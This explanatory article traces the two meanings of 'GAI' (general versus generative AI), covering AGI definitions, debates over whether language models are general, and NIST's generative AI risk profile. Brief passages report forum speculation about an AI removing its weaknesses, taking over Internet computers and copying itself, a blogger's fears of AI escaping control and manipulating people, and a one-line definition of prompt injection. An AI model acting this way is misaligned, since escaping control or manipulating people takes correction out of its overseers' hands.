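# "GAI": general AI or generative AI

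## What general AI, AGI and generative AI mean

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), GAI can stand for general artificial intelligence or generative artificial intelligence. General AI is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, usually at human level or above. Generative AI produces new content such as text, images, audio, video or computer code. The sentence "The board has banned GAI from the company's products" could therefore mean that the board has ruled out a technology that many researchers think nobody has built, or that it has ruled out chatbots and image generators, which are already widely sold.

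"General" describes the range of tasks a system can handle, while "generative" describes the kind of output it produces. In principle a system can have either property without the other, but the two are easy to confuse because the best-known AI systems of the 2020s, chatbots such as ChatGPT, both generate text and handle a very wide range of requests.

### General AI and its opposite

"General artificial intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) mean the same thing. AGI has been the usual name since the mid-2000s, when a group of researchers chose it as a book title. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He wrote that AGI and molecular nanotechnology might arrive in the first decades of the twenty-first century and upset the military balance. He added that molecular manufacturing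 could run entirely by itself with computation "equivalent to humanoid artificial intelligence".

Recent definitions also measure AGI against people, though they disagree about which people and which abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" as its standard, meaning both breadth and depth of skill. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical AI that does at least as well as humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. This standard looks higher, since no single adult is good at almost everything, but the definition doesn't specify which humans it means. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, adds autonomy and an economic test: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at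 most economically valuable work".

The usual opposite of general AI is narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones. Bengio and colleagues' examples are ranking web search results, classifying species of animals and playing chess. A narrow system can be far better than any person at its task, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic.

### Generative AI

Bengio and colleagues define generative AI as AI that can create new content by learning patterns from existing data and producing outputs that reflect those patterns. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) use a slightly different definition, from the policy researcher Helen Toner, in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a guide for AI developers from the University of California, Berkeley. Under Toner's definition, a system is generative if generating content is its primary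 function. ChatGPT and Midjourney meet both definitions. A warehouse robot that also describes what it sees may meet only the first, because it can create text but that isn't its primary function.

Neither definition includes human-level ability or the ability to do more than one task, so a program that can only write limericks, even poor ones, is generative AI. GenAI is the other common abbreviation of "generative AI".

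### Four combinations

Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of system.

| | Not generative | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| **Not general** | A spam filter | An image generator that can draw only human faces |
| **General** | A hypothetical general agent whose outputs are actions | A leading language model of 2026 (general on some definitions) |

The spam filter reads a message and decides whether it is spam. The face generator creates new pictures, but only of faces. That restriction matters because Bengio and colleagues count full-scale image generators, such as Midjourney and DALL-E 3, as general-purpose systems. They do so because people can use these generators for many different things.

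A general system that is not generative is harder to find. The clearest case is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that chooses whatever actions best serve its goal in any environment. Nobody can run it, because the calculation it requires is uncomputable. Some real systems that are not generative are partly general, though none of them approaches the range of human abilities. Barrett and colleagues list MuZero, a game-playing program whose outputs are moves, among general-purpose systems. Bengio and colleagues include models that control robots by taking in images and instructions in ordinary language and returning motor commands.

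A machine that matched people on almost all cognitive tasks would probably be generative by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because they count writing and programming among those tasks. It might not count as generative under Toner's test, because producing content need not be its main job. Full AGI is therefore independent of generative output only if "generative" refers to a system's purpose, whereas generality in the loose sense of handling a wide range of tasks is fully independent of it.

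### Whether language models are already general

Researchers disagree about the last cell of the table. A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks, and the leading ones now also write software, operate computers and prove theorems. These models are generative, but whether they are also general AI depends largely on whether "general" means breadth alone or breadth at a certain level of ability.

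Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defines AGI by breadth alone. Interviewed by the science journalist Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), he argued that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. He concedes that predicting the next word is a single task, like playing chess. But doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and once a model has both, users can ask it to do an open-ended set of things. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task.

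A more demanding case comes from Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature* by four academics in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes their conclusion: "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent." They require both breadth across domains and strong performance within them, and, as Johnson recounts in an article for the University of California, they weigh the evidence in tiers:

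- The lowest tier asks for basic literacy and conversation good enough for a Turing test, in which a judge chatting by text has to tell machine from human. In a 2025 experiment judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
- The expert tier asks for gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier asks for revolutionary scientific discoveries.

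Chen and colleagues place the leading models in the first two tiers and argue that general intelligence does not require the third, since hardly any human reaches it. They answer familiar objections by asking whether people would pass the same test. They note that people have false memories, just as models confidently state falsehoods. They also argue that lacking a body does not rule out intelligence, since Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not make him less intelligent. One critical reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to the technical-sounding "AGI", and objects more fundamentally to the question itself.

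Company leaders have made the claim with less argument. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a body of AGI researchers, points out that neither man named a definition or a test. It also reviews the published results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where a system has to work out the goal for itself, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. These are strong results on adapting to the unfamiliar, which critics had long called a weak point of language models. But the testers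 had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and there is no generally accepted test that would.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from stricter definitions. *A Definition of AGI* turns its "well-educated adult" into a score from 0% to 100%, using the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on one of the ten components. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that a system has to match the adult across the whole profile of abilities, and that these models' profiles are uneven, with deep knowledge alongside serious deficits, notably in storing long-term memories. However, the scores are from October 2025, almost a year before Astra, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) objects that existing benchmarks do not cover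 everything general intelligence needs, a problem that newer scores could not resolve.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also treat human-level AGI as a future milestone, writing in *From AGI to ASI* that it may come within reach in the next decade or less. An earlier group at the company proposed a scale that treats AGI as a matter of degree. According to Scientific American, in 2023 the group rated ChatGPT and similar systems "emerging AGI", meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

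*Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) is the most direct comparison of the two ideas, but it is now dated because it examines the chatbots of mid-2023, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Ben Goertzel, who had helped to popularise the name AGI, argued that these systems were still narrow AI, although they could do so many things that their narrowness was hard to see. He called them "closed-scope" because a language model could handle only a subset of the tasks that people had already demonstrated on the Internet, even if that subset was larger than any one person's repertoire. Humans, by contrast, had worked out many of the things the Internet now teaches within the past hundred years, without examples to copy. Goertzel concluded that gradually improving language models was not a practical way to reach human-level AGI, though they might serve as a component of it.

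Part of that argument is now harder to defend. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof on a long-open question about whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof is hard to describe as staying within the set of tasks already demonstrated online. An internal model more capable than Astra generated it, and OpenAI then used Astra to put it into a form that a computer can check, and to verify it. AGI Society therefore cautions against crediting Astra with the discovery. Goertzel remains unpersuaded. He told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, argues that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole Internet to learn what it knows.

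Pei Wang of Temple University, who has worked on AGI since before it had the name, has different reasons for refusing to equate AGI with language models. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introductory page that he last updated in February 2026, Wang (2007) complains that the media and large companies have led many people to treat the two as the same thing. He sets out several readings of the "G". It can mean solving every problem that humans can solve, the reading under which language models look like the right path. It can also mean solving every computable problem, as with AIXI, or being able to try any problem that the system can represent, which is roughly the aim of his own reasoning system, NARS. He dismisses a further reading, "can solve all problems", as one that no AGI researcher has proposed. Wang argues that language models are one of several approaches to a goal on which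 the field has never agreed, and that announcements of AGI's arrival are for now personal opinions. He does not try to prove that language models fall short.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, reach a similar conclusion from outside the AGI community. They count eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a model performs and whether those tasks appeared in its training, and note that most papers don't specify which one they use. Commercial interest makes agreement even less likely. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and tend to follow what each company's best model can do.

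So the dispute is partly about facts and largely about words. A writer who accepts the argument of Chen and colleagues can call a chatbot "GAI" and mean either general AI or generative AI.

### General-purpose AI and foundation models

Policy writers also use a third term, general-purpose AI (GPAI). Bengio and colleagues use it for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, in contrast to narrow AI. Like "general AI", the term emphasizes range, but it does not require human-level ability and it describes products that already exist. Most GPAI systems are also generative AI, since they produce text, images or video, but the category also includes robot controllers and models that predict the structures of many classes of biological molecule.

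A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses, for instance by training it further on medical images. Barrett and colleagues treat "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model" as the same thing and write "GPAI/foundation models" throughout. They have a separate entry for the general-purpose AI system, which is the finished product that people use. Such a system can do a range of distinct tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. The entry excludes systems built for one fixed purpose, such as voice recognition.

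Barrett and colleagues use "generative AI" only for issues specific to synthetic text, images and other media. But they warn that the term often appears in other documents with roughly the meaning they give to GPAI or foundation models. In those documents, it has come to refer more to the range of things a model can do than to the kind of output it produces. A risk assessment of "generative AI" may therefore cover everything a versatile model can do, including helping someone break into a computer network, and its author may have no view on human-level AI.

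## GAI as general artificial intelligence

General AI is the older meaning of "GAI", but there is little sign that "GAI" was ever its standard abbreviation. A group of researchers considered it as a name in 2001 or 2002, about twenty years before ChatGPT made generative AI famous, and rejected it. It later appeared occasionally in forum comments, in a 2018 article about the US Air Force and in a 2023 blog post. The usual abbreviation was AGI, and many writers wrote "general AI" in full.

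### Why the researchers chose AGI

Ben Goertzel (2011) recalled in a blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he said he also disliked the title because he was applying machine learning to genomic data and to the sentiment of chat messages at the time, and he thought this narrower work was real AI too.

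The futurist Ray Kurzweil used the name "strong AI", which also had problems. Its opposite is "weak AI", which Goertzel thought needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems. He pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue was rather strong at chess. Kurzweil avoided this problem by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but those words aren't opposites. Philosophers had also given "strong AI" another meaning. According to Goertzel, John Searle used it for the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one.

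Goertzel therefore asked friends and colleagues for suggestions by email. According to the interview, they discussed broad AI, wide AI and general AI. Pei Wang, who had worked for Goertzel and was contributing to the book, wanted "general artificial intelligence", or GAI, because Chinese puts the words in that order. The others rejected the abbreviation because, read as a word, it sounds like "gay", which they thought wouldn't work in American culture at the time. They settled on "artificial general intelligence".

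Goertzel's two accounts differ on who suggested the winning name. In 2011 he credited Shane Legg, a former employee who had by then co-founded DeepMind. In the interview he thought it was either Legg or Peter Voss, another AI researcher in the discussion, and added that perhaps both men believe they invented it. The 2011 account is closer to the events and he expressed no doubt in it, but his later uncertainty is a good reason not to treat the credit as settled. Gubrud had published the phrase before either of them, in 1997, though Goertzel learned this only after the book had appeared.

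The evidence about GAI is weaker because Goertzel mentions Wang's proposal only in the interview, not in the 2011 post. The story of its rejection therefore rests on one person's memory of private emails from many years earlier. There is no obvious reason to doubt him. If he is right, GAI was one of several names considered by a few people who did not have a satisfactory one, rather than an established term that AGI displaced.

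AGI also had an advantage besides its sound. Psychologists already spoke of "general intelligence", or the *g* factor, which they try to measure with IQ tests. Legg and Voss reasoned that a machine version of it would be artificial general intelligence. The two word orders thus group the same three words differently:

- AGI is an artificial form of *general intelligence*.
- GAI is a general form of *artificial intelligence*.

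Writers who know the term "AI" and want a term that contrasts with "narrow AI" will easily come up with "general AI", even if they have never heard of Wang's proposal or Chinese word order.

Goertzel never much liked the winning name. He thought "artificial" wrongly suggested a tool, and that no real system could be completely general. He also complained that nobody clearly knew what "intelligence" meant. He told the interviewer that he much preferred "synthetic intelligence", which Joscha Bach likes, but that it hadn't caught on.

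AGI did catch on. Researchers who shared this aim started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009, as Wang recounts, and later formed a society. Wang adopted the name too. Within about ten years of proposing GAI, he helped edit a book whose title includes AGI, a 2012 collection on the foundations of the field. *Introduction*, the opening chapter, which he wrote with Goertzel, uses "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)".

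### Chinese word order and BIGAI

The Chinese term that Wang had in mind is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). *Tōngyòng* means "general" or "general-purpose", *réngōng* means "artificial" and *zhìnéng* means "intelligence". The last two words together are the ordinary Chinese term for AI. A word-for-word translation is therefore "general artificial intelligence", even when the author means the same thing as English-speaking researchers do by AGI.

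The best-known English name that keeps this order is "Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence" (BIGAI), in which the last three letters of the acronym stand for general AI. The institute is a non-profit research organisation with links to Peking University and Tsinghua University. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a state-backed project that began in 2020 and openly aims at AGI. Zhu Songchun, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles, manages its core team.

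In running text, the institute mostly follows English usage. BIGAI's *About Us* introduces "A Dedicated Team in Pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence" and describes a "small data, big tasks" approach to developing AGI. The older order still appears in places, such as a June 2023 post on BIGAI's English website about "the pursuit of general artificial intelligence". BIGAI's *AI gets a mind of its own*, an article in Chinese and English, has both forms. The Chinese text uses 通用人工智能 and "AGI" within a few lines of each other, and the English version uses "artificial general intelligence".

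The institute keeps "General Artificial Intelligence" as a proper name but generally uses "AGI" when it abbreviates the technology, even in Chinese. This evidence comes from only a few pages by one organisation, and other translators may choose differently. Someone who finds "GAI" in a translation from Chinese should still check the original for 通用, because the abbreviation may follow the Chinese word order. Even if 通用 appears, the author may have meant either human-level AI or only general-purpose AI.

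### GAI in discussions of AI risk

The acronym also remained in use in English among people who discussed the dangers of advanced AI, including some on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. One post there, *a less wrong singularity article*, was an invitation for readers to turn Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments about a sudden leap in machine intelligence into a paper for the journal *Minds and Machines*. The exchange probably took place around 21 November 2009, the date of a comment that someone copied into the discussion.

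Some commenters under the post argued about whether people could defeat a superintelligence by exploiting its weaknesses. One doubted that an artificial mind would bother to remove its own blind spots, since it would have no evolved motives. Someone began a reply with "You have granted a GAI paperclip maximiser." A paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment, is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The person replying argued that this goal would be enough to motivate the AI to remove its weaknesses, because humans might exploit them to destroy it, and then it would make fewer paperclips.

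"GAI" appeared at least twice more in the same discussion, once beside "a technologically superior alien species" as an example of a force that could overwhelm humanity. Other comments there used "AGI" for the same idea. Nobody explained either abbreviation, presumably because the subject made the meaning obvious.

About two years later, the meaning was less obvious in the comments on a LessWrong interview. A user of the site had interviewed Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, about the risks of AI. The interview seems to date from 2012, because Demski described 2017 as five years away. Readers debated whether an AI could take over computers across the Internet. One objected that "the global infrastructure" was fragile and "not optimized for running a GAI". Another, who referred to a system "not optimized for a Global AI", suggested that the AI could split or copy itself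 to handle many tasks at once.

The mistake is understandable, because the word "global" appeared in the same sentence as "GAI" and the subject was an AI spread across the world's computers. It did little harm, since a general AI that had taken over the Internet would also be global. The next person to reply disputed whether the AI could acquire the computers, and didn't correct the expansion. This is only one reader's mistake, but it suggests that by 2012 not every regular reader of AI-risk discussions recognised "GAI".

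Another abbreviation in the same thread, "ASI", has since changed its meaning. A third commenter complained that "AI" had become "a dangerously overloaded term", and proposed to separate AGI from ASI, meaning specialised artificial intelligence. The commenter suggested that humans with ASI might compete with an AGI. The commenter, writing in 2012, meant people using narrow tools, such as software for proving that programs are secure. ASI now usually stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as in the title *From AGI to ASI*. A reader in 2026 could take the comment to mean that people would have a superintelligence on their side. Another participant admitted in reply that the terminology had "drifted" during the thread.

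These were casual comments, and research papers on the subject were more consistent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of work on these risks, uses "AGI" for the systems and "AGI safety" for the field. It refers to a 2014 survey and a 2017 inventory of AGI projects. If "GAI" had been the standard abbreviation in older writing about AI risk, a survey of that writing would probably have explained it.

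### "General AI" without the acronym

Several well-known texts of the 2010s put "general" before "AI" or "artificial intelligence" but do not use the abbreviation "GAI". A reader who remembers "general AI" from an official report may wrongly assume that "GAI" was its official short form.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the US government's main AI report of the period, uses the heading term "General AI (sometimes called Artificial General Intelligence, or AGI)". The White House's National Science and Technology Council, which published the report, meant a notional future system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council agreed with private-sector experts that such a system was at least decades away. A footnote on forecasts, which ranged from 2030 to centuries ahead, switches to "AGI". The list of forty acronyms at the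 end includes AGI but not GAI.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), an updated briefing on military AI, defines "General AI" in similar wording and classifies every system of the time as "Narrow AI" instead. The definition doesn't abbreviate either term.

Outside government, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) set out the research plans of the company GoodAI in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a machine to learn skills gradually, guided by a teacher, until it could solve as many tasks as most humans, at least as accurately. Their introduction opens with the words "The search for general artificial intelligence (AI)", abbreviating only the last two words instead of introducing "GAI", and they then wrote "general AI". They evidently knew the term "artificial general intelligence", because they cited Goertzel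 and Pennachin's book of that name, which they dated to 2007, although Goertzel gives 2005.

*AI-GAs* (2019) proposes "AI-generating algorithms", programs that would produce general AI, and discusses the danger of starting a runaway process that ends in an intelligence superior to our own. Its full title ends in "general artificial intelligence", and its section on safety uses "general AI". The "GA" in "AI-GA" stands for "generating algorithm", but a reader who skims the paper could easily mistake it for "general AI" or even generative AI.

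"General AI" was an ordinary expression in both research and policy before 2022. The evidence that "GAI" was its usual abbreviation is much weaker and consists of one rejected proposal, scattered comments and occasional articles. A handful of texts cannot show how often people used each form, and "GAI" may have been more common in some circles than these examples suggest.

### A late use, after ChatGPT

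The old meaning remained in use after chatbots became popular. In May 2023 Richard Coyne, who blogs about technology, media and culture, contrasted narrow AI with "general artificial intelligence (GAI)", which he described as an attempt to reproduce the human ability to reason, argue and create across many contexts. He suggested that one test of GAI was whether a system could hold a reasonable conversation, combining facts, asking questions, making judgements and improving over time. He wrote that ChatGPT "seems to exhibit many of these GAI capabilities".

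Coyne was mainly interested in warnings that such systems might escape human control. He retold an analogy by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in which people today resemble Neanderthals who welcome a few *Homo sapiens* to their campfire and are eventually wiped out by them. He also worried that the systems might break through computer security or manipulate people into operating machines for them. He called the systems GAI for most of the post, but once wrote "AGI" for the same thing.

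In one passage, Coyne described "text-based, generative AI of the kind ably demonstrated in ChatGPT", which learns from large collections of human writing. In the next sentence, he wrote that the "performance of GAIs improves over time" as they continue to learn. A reader who saw only this passage would reasonably take "GAIs" to mean "generative AIs". Only the definition near the top of the post shows that Coyne meant general AI.

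## GAI as generative AI in NIST's profile and other texts

In July 2024, about fourteen months after Coyne's blog post, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to the risks of generative AI that uses "GAI" as the abbreviation throughout. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurements and technical standards. Some lawyers and academics were using "GAI" in the same sense at about the same time. NIST's guide defines the acronym unusually precisely, and more narrowly than most readers would guess.

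### A companion to the risk framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) is a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023 to help organisations deal with the risks of any kind of AI. The framework divides this work into the functions govern, map, measure and manage. A "profile" applies these functions to a particular setting or technology, in this case generative AI. Both documents are voluntary.

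NIST wrote the profile in response to *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST consulted a public working group, the "GAI PWG", which concentrated on governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release and reporting incidents. The catalogue entry for the finished profile, which credits Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), also uses the acronym, with "GAI" and "GAI Risk" among its keywords.

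### What the first footnote includes and leaves out

The profile's title and opening paragraph spell out "generative AI", and the second paragraph introduces the abbreviation as "Generative AI (GAI)". NIST defines the term in the first footnote, which begins by quoting the executive order. Generative AI is the class of models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce "derived synthetic content", which can include images, video, audio and text. This definition is close to the one Bengio and colleagues use, and it would cover any generative system, even an image generator that can draw only human faces.

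NIST then narrows the term. It acknowledges that some GAI does not come from foundation models, but adds that "for purposes of this document, GAI generally refers to generative foundation models." To count, a system therefore has to produce content and be a foundation model, trained on broad data. The large language model behind a chatbot meets both conditions. The face generator produces content but was trained only on faces, so it is generative AI under the executive order but generally not "GAI" in the profile.

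Because of this restriction, NIST's "GAI" implies some generality, even though the G stands for "generative". The same footnote quotes the order's description of one subcategory, "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training) and are "applicable across a wide range of contexts". NIST's GAI thus overlaps heavily with what policy writers call general-purpose AI, and neither requires human-level ability.

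### What NIST means by a GAI risk

NIST lists twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse. Another footnote offers one way to group them:

- **Faults in the technology:** confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias or homogenization (outputs that are too uniform); and value chain and component integration, which covers data and parts from suppliers that nobody has properly checked.
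- **Misuse by people:** information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system; obscene, degrading or abusive content; information integrity, mainly the spread of falsehoods; and information security, which includes hacking.
- **Effects on society:** environmental impacts and intellectual property.
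- **All three groups:** data privacy.

Confabulation is NIST's name for false content that a system presents with confidence, which most people call hallucination. NIST attributes it to the way generative models produce outputs that approximate the statistical patterns of their training data. A language model does this by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A likely continuation is often but not always true, so the model can state a falsehood or contradict what it wrote earlier. In NIST's example, a confabulated summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. The model may also invent reasoning or citations that make the mistake harder to notice.

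The risk of confabulation, such as inventing a court case, comes directly from generating content. A spam filter that misjudges a message does not invent anything. NIST adds that confabulation is mostly a problem for text, since people often want a picture or video to show something that never happened. Some commenters had told the agency that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. That may be why it prefers "confabulation", although doctors also use that word to describe patients.

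Weapons information from a language model is dangerous when it is accurate. Much of the relevant knowledge is already public, but NIST is concerned that a model could help someone without scientific training to analyse it. In 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to people planning a biological attack, and noted that making such a weapon would still take expertise, materials and equipment. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they cannot show how much help a model from late 2026 would give.

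The same entry covers chemical and biological design tools, which NIST describes as "highly specialized AI systems trained on scientific data". They might help to design new harmful agents in ways that text-based models cannot. These tools fit awkwardly with a definition based on models trained on broad data, but the word "generally" in the footnote probably allows for them.

"GAI risk" in the profile therefore includes both bad content that a model produces, such as confabulation, and harm that it enables people to do, which is mainly what the weapons entry covers. A program that could write only short poems might still get its facts wrong, but it would not help anyone build a weapon.

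Even so, the profile does not cover the dangers that most worried people who used "GAI" for general AI. NIST restricted it to risks that already had a base of evidence and left out speculative ones that might come from "more advanced, future GAI systems". None of the twelve categories is about a system that escapes human control, which was Coyne's main worry. NIST did not apply the restriction very strictly. The section on weapons opens with "In the future", and NIST concedes there that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it describes. NIST also left open whether it would add risks in later versions.

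### GAI and GenAI inside NIST

NIST was already using two abbreviations for generative AI in 2024. The text of its draft profile used "GAI", but the file name contained "GenAI-Profile". The links in a comment that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) sent the agency that June show the file name. The comment itself used "generative AI (GAI)".

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published eight months after the final profile, uses "generative AI (GenAI)" rather than "GAI". The report classifies attacks on machine-learning systems, and the attacks it discusses depend on whether the system is generative or "predictive AI (PredAI)". Under predictive AI, it describes evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the system misreads it, for instance by making a stop sign look like a speed limit sign to a car's software. Prompt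 injection, in which an attacker gives a model text that makes it behave in unintended ways, appears only under generative AI.

A reader who sees "GenAI" and "PredAI" together is unlikely to think of general AI. But the 2025 report's terms did not replace "GAI" across the agency. An April 2026 copy of the profile's catalogue entry still has Autio and colleagues' original keywords. Anyone searching NIST's publications for work on generative AI has to try both "GAI" and "GenAI".

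### Lawyers, academics and teachers

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, "Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools", on 29 July 2024. It advises lawyers on their ethical duties when they use such tools and abbreviates generative AI as "GAI". The ABA is unlikely to have taken the abbreviation from NIST's final profile, which was released only three days earlier, although the draft was already public. Muchman (2024), writing in the magazine *The Bar Examiner* to explain the opinion to the officials who admit new lawyers, also used "generative artificial intelligence (GAI)".

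Other writers changed the abbreviation when discussing the same documents. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* (2025) uses "GenAI" in describing the ABA's opinion. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a client summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls NIST's AI 600-1 the "GenAI Profile" and lists the risks that "GenAI" creates. Schlenoff's slides for a 2026 keynote on standards also call it the "NIST GenAI Profile". Readers who know the profile only through such summaries may never learn that NIST wrote "GAI".

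Academic writers have used both abbreviations. *The Impact of AI on Academic Research and Publishing* (Lund, Lamba and Oh, 2024) lists them together in its definitions, as "Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI, GAI...)". It defines the term as AI that generates new content "rather than only classifying or predicting outcomes". Vassilev and colleagues draw roughly the same distinction between GenAI and PredAI.

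*Exploring the Applications of Generative AI in High School STEM Education* (Masilamony, 2024) introduces "Generative AI (GAI)" in its first sentence and uses the abbreviation to name two groups in its education experiment. The paper's citation line gives August 2024, but it appeared online in October 2025. The study tested 170 physics students at a high school in Texas. After a lecture, one group studied without outside resources, one with Google, one with Bing AI, a chatbot that used GPT-4, and one with Bing AI and a short course on using it well. Masilamony named the third group "GAI" and the fourth "GAI-LP", for "literacy program". The study found some benefit to the students' performance and a larger effect on their engagement with the subject.

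The paper also describes GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as "an early GAI model", and reports that high schools generally respond to generative AI by "banning GAI outright". A reader who has seen the definition will understand that neither phrase refers to human-level AI.

These texts all use "GAI" to mean generative AI, but their definitions differ in scope. The image generator that draws only faces is GAI under the definitions used by Masilamony and by Lund and colleagues, which require only that a system generate new content. NIST's profile would usually exclude it. Readers may therefore need to check a claim about "GAI" in one of these texts before applying it to another.

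These texts show that "GAI" was an accepted short form of generative AI by 2024, and that several writers preferred "GenAI" even when summarising documents that used "GAI". There are too few of them to conclude that one abbreviation has become standard in law or in education.

### The profile's status in late 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Later that month he signed another order, in the Federal Register (2025), which made "global AI dominance" a goal of US policy. NIST did not withdraw the profile, AI 600-1, and in mid-2026 its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offered it as the guide to the risks of generative AI. The revocation also leaves the meaning of "GAI" in the profile unchanged, because the footnote quotes the order's definition instead of just referring to it. But a writer who borrows that definition should not present it as current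 US policy.

The framework behind the profile is changing. The Action Plan, published in July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST (2026) listed this among its tasks in a March presentation, and by August the website for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) described a revised version as "in progress". The instruction does not mention the profile, but the profile has categories for information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias, so revising the framework will probably eventually lead to changes in the profile.

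In a newer order, on 29 September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI", but existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being, as Dickey reported in *AI by any other name*. NIST has begun to comply, and its project on AI and cybersecurity is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*. On 9 November it released a draft successor to the 2025 report on attacks. In the draft, Hamin (2026) and four co-authors write about the security of "SI systems". The announcement from NIST (2026) expands the abbreviation as "Super Intelligence (SI)" and uses neither "GAI" nor "GenAI".

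The new term is also confusing, since "superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and NIST now applies it to systems it called AI a few months ago. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI". If NIST revises the generative AI profile under the new rule, it may have to replace "GAI" with an abbreviation without "AI".

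## When one meaning is mistaken for the other

Readers can make two mistakes with "GAI". They can expand the acronym wrongly, for example by taking NIST's "GAI" to mean general AI, or they can treat generative AI and AGI as the same thing. Writing out the full term corrects the first mistake. It does little for the second, because someone who pictures every chatbot as a human-level mind can read "generative artificial intelligence" and still do so.

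### Treating generative AI and AGI as the same thing

Readers can confuse generative AI with general AI even when a text doesn't use the acronym "GAI". In *"AI" discourse as misinformation*, an article for the journalism website Nieman Lab, Kaiser blames the habit of writing plain "AI". He charted the terms in US news coverage from November 2020 to November 2023 and found that journalists typically wrote "AI" without specifying a type. He argues that readers then fill in the meaning from decades of popular fiction and often imagine something closer to AGI than to the chatbot in the story. The vagueness also lets technology companies define "AI" to their own benefit.

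Kaiser's chart counts words in articles, so it cannot show how readers understood them. He also points out that only 18% of Americans had used a model like ChatGPT, while more than half were concerned about AI. But people can worry about a product they have never used, perhaps because it might take their job, without mistaking it for AGI.

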